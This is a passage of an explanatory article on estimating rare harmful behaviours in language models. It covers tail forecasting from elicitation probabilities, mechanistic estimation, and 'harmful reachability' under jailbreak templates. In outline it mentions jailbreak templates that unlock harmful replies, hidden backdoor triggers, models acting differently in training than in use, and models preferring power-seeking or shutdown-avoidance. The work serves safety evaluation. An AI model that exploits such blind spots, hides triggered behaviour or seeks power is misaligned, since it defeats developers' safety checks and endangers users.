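With 65,000 inputs, step 4 gives over 4 billion combinations, and a sorting method avoids checking them one by one. But step 4 treats the two parts as independent, and step 2 only makes them uncorrelated. For example, if a number is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, it is uncorrelated with its square, although it determines the square completely.

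### Which estimates to trust

In Wu and Hilton's comparison, both kinds of importance sampling did better than QLD, and QLD did better than fitting a bell curve. The version that samples each token position independently did better on the smaller models, and the version that uses a random walk did better on the larger ones, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in larger models. Results also varied a good deal between input distributions.

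The scoring method affects this ranking. Wu and Hilton's measure penalises an estimate ten times too low about five times as heavily as one ten times too high. The penalty for an estimate of zero is infinite, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody has the true probabilities in practice. They found that without the adjustment, importance sampling often gave zero for the rarest targets because it had found no input that produced them, while QLD tended to overestimate.

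A third proposed approach breaks a rare event into a series of less rare ones. For instance, an event with a probability of 10⁻⁸ can be split into eight steps, each with a probability of one tenth. The method starts with a population of context vectors, keeps those closest to ranking t first, copies and slightly varies them, and repeats until t ranks first. The variations follow a distribution fitted to ordinary context vectors, so the estimate can be no more accurate than that fit.

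On a measure that treats errors in both directions about equally, the new method beat QLD on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with it on the two-layer model. QLD did better on measures that penalise underestimates heavily, because it tends to overestimate. Underestimates are worse in a safety check because they can hide a real failure, while overestimates waste effort. An importance sampling estimate of zero is as inconclusive as the failed searches on Falcon-7b.

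All these experiments concern single tokens from small models. The Alignment Research Center points out that a developer worried about one token could block it, and that the behaviours people fear usually take many tokens.

### Estimates without a successful input

Importance sampling performed better than extrapolation in the Alignment Research Center's comparison, but the center is more interested in extrapolation because some behaviours may be too hard to find by search. Its example is SHA-256, a standard function that turns any input into a random-looking string of 256 bits. Finding an input that gives a chosen string is infeasible, but if we treat the output as random, we can estimate the probability of that string as 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻⁷⁷.

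The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets the general research goal of estimating a network's average output from its structure at least as accurately as sampling could with the same computation. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Someone who knows the three conditions are required and independent can estimate each probability separately from about a million samples and multiply the estimates to get 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling the catastrophe itself would take about 10¹⁸ runs.

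*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate the average output of simple networks with random parameters and no attention layers. The method calculates how each layer changes a summary of the input distribution, without running the network on any input. The summary consists of averages, variances, correlations and some measures of how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. In theory, if the network is wide enough, the method is faster than sampling by a factor equal to the width. On networks 256 units wide, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation.

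Mechanistic estimation did even better on rare events. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that, with the same amount of computation as N samples, the method sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times lower than 1/N to within 30% of the true value.

The method is harder to apply to trained networks. In a random network, the simplest departures from a bell curve matter most, but training can make particular complicated ones important, and the method would need a way to identify which to track. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* also lists real-world inputs as an open problem, because developers know the distribution of those inputs only through examples. Nobody can yet use this method to estimate the probability that a chatbot will give a harmful reply.

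### What a low estimate says about an adversary

If the total probability of some bad behaviour under D is below δ, every input with a D-probability above δ must be safe, because a single bad one would push the total past δ. This bound does not constrain rarer inputs, and the ε/p(c) bound on the training loss has much the same limitation.

An adversary needs only one prompt that produces the behaviour. There are about 10⁴⁷ ten-token prompts over a vocabulary of 50,000, so to rule out all of them, a developer would have to show that the probability of the behaviour on a uniformly drawn prompt is below about 10⁻⁴⁷. At 10⁻⁹, the lowest probability in Wu and Hilton's tests, up to 10³⁸ of these prompts could still produce the behaviour.

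A narrower D makes the task easier. If attackers build prompts from four phrases, each with 1,000 options, there are 10¹² possible prompts, and a δ below 10⁻¹² would rule out the behaviour on all of them. This would be useful because 10¹² prompts are too many to run one by one, but the result would not apply to prompts with a fifth phrase or a new option.

The guarantee weakens gradually if an attacker uses the same prompts as D but at different frequencies. The limit on the attacker's success rate grows with the largest ratio of a prompt's frequency in the attack to its frequency in D, as in Saunshi and colleagues' bound for classification tasks. If that ratio is 10⁶ and δ is 10⁻⁹, the attacker succeeds at most 0.1% of the time.

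These calculations treat δ as a proven limit, but the methods above give estimates that may be too low. To rule out the behaviour on every prompt in a set of 10¹², an estimate would also have to be precise enough to distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹² from zero.

The Alignment Research Center nevertheless sees a use for very wide distributions. A model might behave well when it detects that it is in training and badly once people use it. If D gives some probability to every input the model could meet in use, a good enough estimate of the probability of bad behaviour could reveal the problem even if no sample contained it. Developers could then train the model to lower that estimate. Importance sampling has to find bad inputs first, so using it this way amounts to adversarial training. Extrapolation might let developers reduce the probability of a failure without finding an example.

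### Forecasting from the most dangerous prompts

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) ask how a full-size chatbot that has handled a few hundred test prompts without a failure will behave when users send it a hundred thousand more of the same kind.

A single reply shows only whether the behaviour occurred. Jones and colleagues therefore use the elicitation probability, the probability that a given prompt makes the model produce the behaviour when it samples a reply. Even prompts that the model nearly always refuses can have different elicitation probabilities, such as 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻³. The highest ones in a small test are evidence about the even higher ones that a larger set would contain. Writing e for a prompt's elicitation probability, the method works as follows:

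1. Estimate e for each prompt in the test, and convert it to a score, −ln(−ln e), which rises as e rises.
2. Take the ten highest scores. For each, find the share of test prompts that score at least as high.
3. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of that share against the score.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1 in n, where n is the number of prompts the model will receive. The score at that point gives a forecast of the highest elicitation probability among them.

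The table shows an invented example. The first two rows come from a test, and the others extend the line through them. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts divides the logarithm of e by 1.5.

| Share of prompts at least this dangerous | Elicitation probability | Logarithm (base 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.000001 | −6 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0001 | −4 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.002 | −2.67 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.017 | −1.78 |
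| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.065 | −1.19 |

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent values follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail gives a straight line on this plot. They chose it partly by analogy with the way training loss falls as compute grows. The analogy makes the choice plausible but does not prove that the distribution fits.

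### How accurate the forecasts were

The main tests used requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Another model wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance, and Jones and colleagues forecast from 100 to 1,000 of these how two Claude models and their base versions would respond to much larger sets. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, or of a key word in it. They forecast three quantities:

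- **Worst-query risk** is the highest elicitation probability among n prompts.
- **Behaviour frequency** is the share of prompts with an elicitation probability above some threshold.
- **Aggregate risk** is the chance that at least one of n prompts produces the behaviour when the model answers each once.

Aggregate risk can be high even if no single prompt is likely to elicit a bad reply. If 100,000 prompts each have a 10⁻⁵ probability of eliciting one, the chance of at least one bad reply is 63%.

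The researchers compared their method with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the test prompts' scores, most of which are far from the tail. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast ten times too high or too low.

| Quantity | Fit to the ten highest | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
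| Aggregate risk (from 1,000 prompts) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The tail method was clearly better than the baseline, but its average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is still a factor of 50. Its forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, so some of the others must have missed by a very large margin. It underestimated that risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline.

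In a smaller test with a more realistic measure, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 prompts and counted those that contained the key word. The average error for worst-query risk fell to 0.17, or a factor of about 1.5. They also applied the method to harmless-looking prompts, using 100,000 sets of instructions that gave a model various jobs and personalities. They tried to forecast how often it would choose options such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown in multiple-choice questions. The average error in forecasting the share of instructions that would make it prefer such an option was 1.05, compared with 4.10 for the baseline.

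### Where the prompts come from

The method assumes that the test prompts and the later prompts come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues varied the number of prompts by a factor of up to 1,000, but not the kind of prompt. Their simulated attackers also did not adjust their prompts after seeing how the model responded.

One of their experiments used the forecasts to choose between two models as writers of attack prompts, given that the better writer cost 10 to 100 times as much per prompt. The forecasts picked the right writer 63% of the time, and 79% of the time when the outcomes differed by more than a factor of 100. The choice matters only because the same target model has a different tail for each writer, so the fitted line describes a model together with a source of prompts. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30 fewer rollouts* raises a similar concern, that a scaling law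 measured across prompts may mostly reflect how much the prompts in the dataset vary.

The forecasts would probably be too low for an adversary who adapts, though this has not been tested. In the invented example, the line reaches an elicitation probability of 0.5 at about 2.4 billion prompts, so an adversary drawing prompts at random would need about that many to expect one that works half the time. An adversary who instead keeps the most promising prompt and improves it might need only a few thousand attempts.

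A hidden trigger, like the one Canale planted in Qwen2.5 models, would be worse still. If none of the test prompts contains the trigger, the ten highest scores cannot help predict what the model does when someone uses it. The same problem could arise without an adversary if a rare type of prompt worked differently from the rest. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a test set may be too small to show the true tail.

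Developers can reduce the problem by testing prompts from real use, including real attacks, and repeating the forecast as new prompts arrive. They could also use an automated attack as the source of prompts and forecast from complete runs of it, since attack success tends to grow smoothly with compute. That forecast would cover only the attacks they had thought to run. Jones and colleagues suggest using forecasts alongside direct searches for bad prompts, because a search can miss a behaviour or find one too rare to matter in ordinary use.

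### The total probability of harmful replies

Measuring elicitation probabilities by repeated sampling is expensive, and many safety tests record only one reply per prompt. Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, propose supplementing that single result with the total probability of harmful replies, which they call harmful reachability. For a prompt x and replies y of L tokens:

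H(x) = sum of q(y | x) over all replies y that a judge labels harmful

H is the elicitation probability of a harmful reply within L tokens. It is defined for a fixed prompt and can take any value from 0 to 1, whereas reachability in the experiments on Falcon and Llama was only a matter of whether some prompt could produce the target.

The full sum is impossible to compute. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) notes that even GPT-2 has about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token continuations. Kapoor and colleagues instead keep only the most likely tokens at each position, stopping once these cover 99% of the probability or once they have two tokens. After eight positions this leaves at most 256 continuations, which another language model labels as harmful or safe.

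If two tokens covered 99% of the probability at each of the eight steps, the tree would contain at least 92% of the total. If they covered only 80%, it would contain 17%. The method counts everything outside the tree as unknown, so its result is a lower limit on H if the judge is right. Eight tokens are only the opening of a reply, and a model can begin to comply and then refuse, or begin to refuse and then comply.

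The researchers tested four open models on 100 harmful requests, first directly and then with 18 ready-made attack templates. The last column gives the highest reachability over the 18 templates.

| Model | Harmful replies, greedy decoding | Reachability, direct request | Requests that any template unlocked | Reachability, best template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0% | 0.004 | 100% | 0.906 |
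| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 0.004 | 100% | 0.907 |
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 0.211 | 100% | 0.782 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 0.002 | 76.7% | 0.144 |

Under greedy decoding, all four models look equally safe when asked directly. But Mistral assigns more than a fifth of its probability to continuations the judge labelled harmful, so a user who sampled several replies would probably get a harmful one.

To check the measure, Kapoor and colleagues sampled 100 full replies for each of 540 combinations of request and template, and had a different model judge them. The rank correlation between reachability and the share of harmful replies was between 0.53 and 0.73, depending on the target model. Harmful replies were 2.6 to 7.4 times as common with the highest-reachability template for each request as with a random one. The measure was less reliable for picking the single best attack. In one automated search against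 a version of DeepSeek-R1, 73.3% of runs found a successful prompt, but the prompt with the highest reachability succeeded in only 31.7% of runs.

Other methods can estimate probabilities too small for such a tree to capture. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) use the model's internal activations to judge which half-written replies are likely to end in the rare event, and repeatedly shift their sampling towards those replies. Parulekar and Liu describe a related method by Angell and colleagues (2026), who alter a model's activations to make harmful replies common and then correct for the change, as in importance sampling.

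These methods measure one prompt at a time, however accurate they become. Kapoor and colleagues extend theirs to attacks by taking the highest reachability among the prompts an attacker has tried. This value cannot fall as the attacker tries more prompts. For Qwen2.5-7B, it rose from 0.004 for the direct request to 0.907 after 18 templates. Mistral had by far the highest reachability on direct requests but was below both Qwen models after the templates, so reachability on direct requests did not predict which model would be the most vulnerable.
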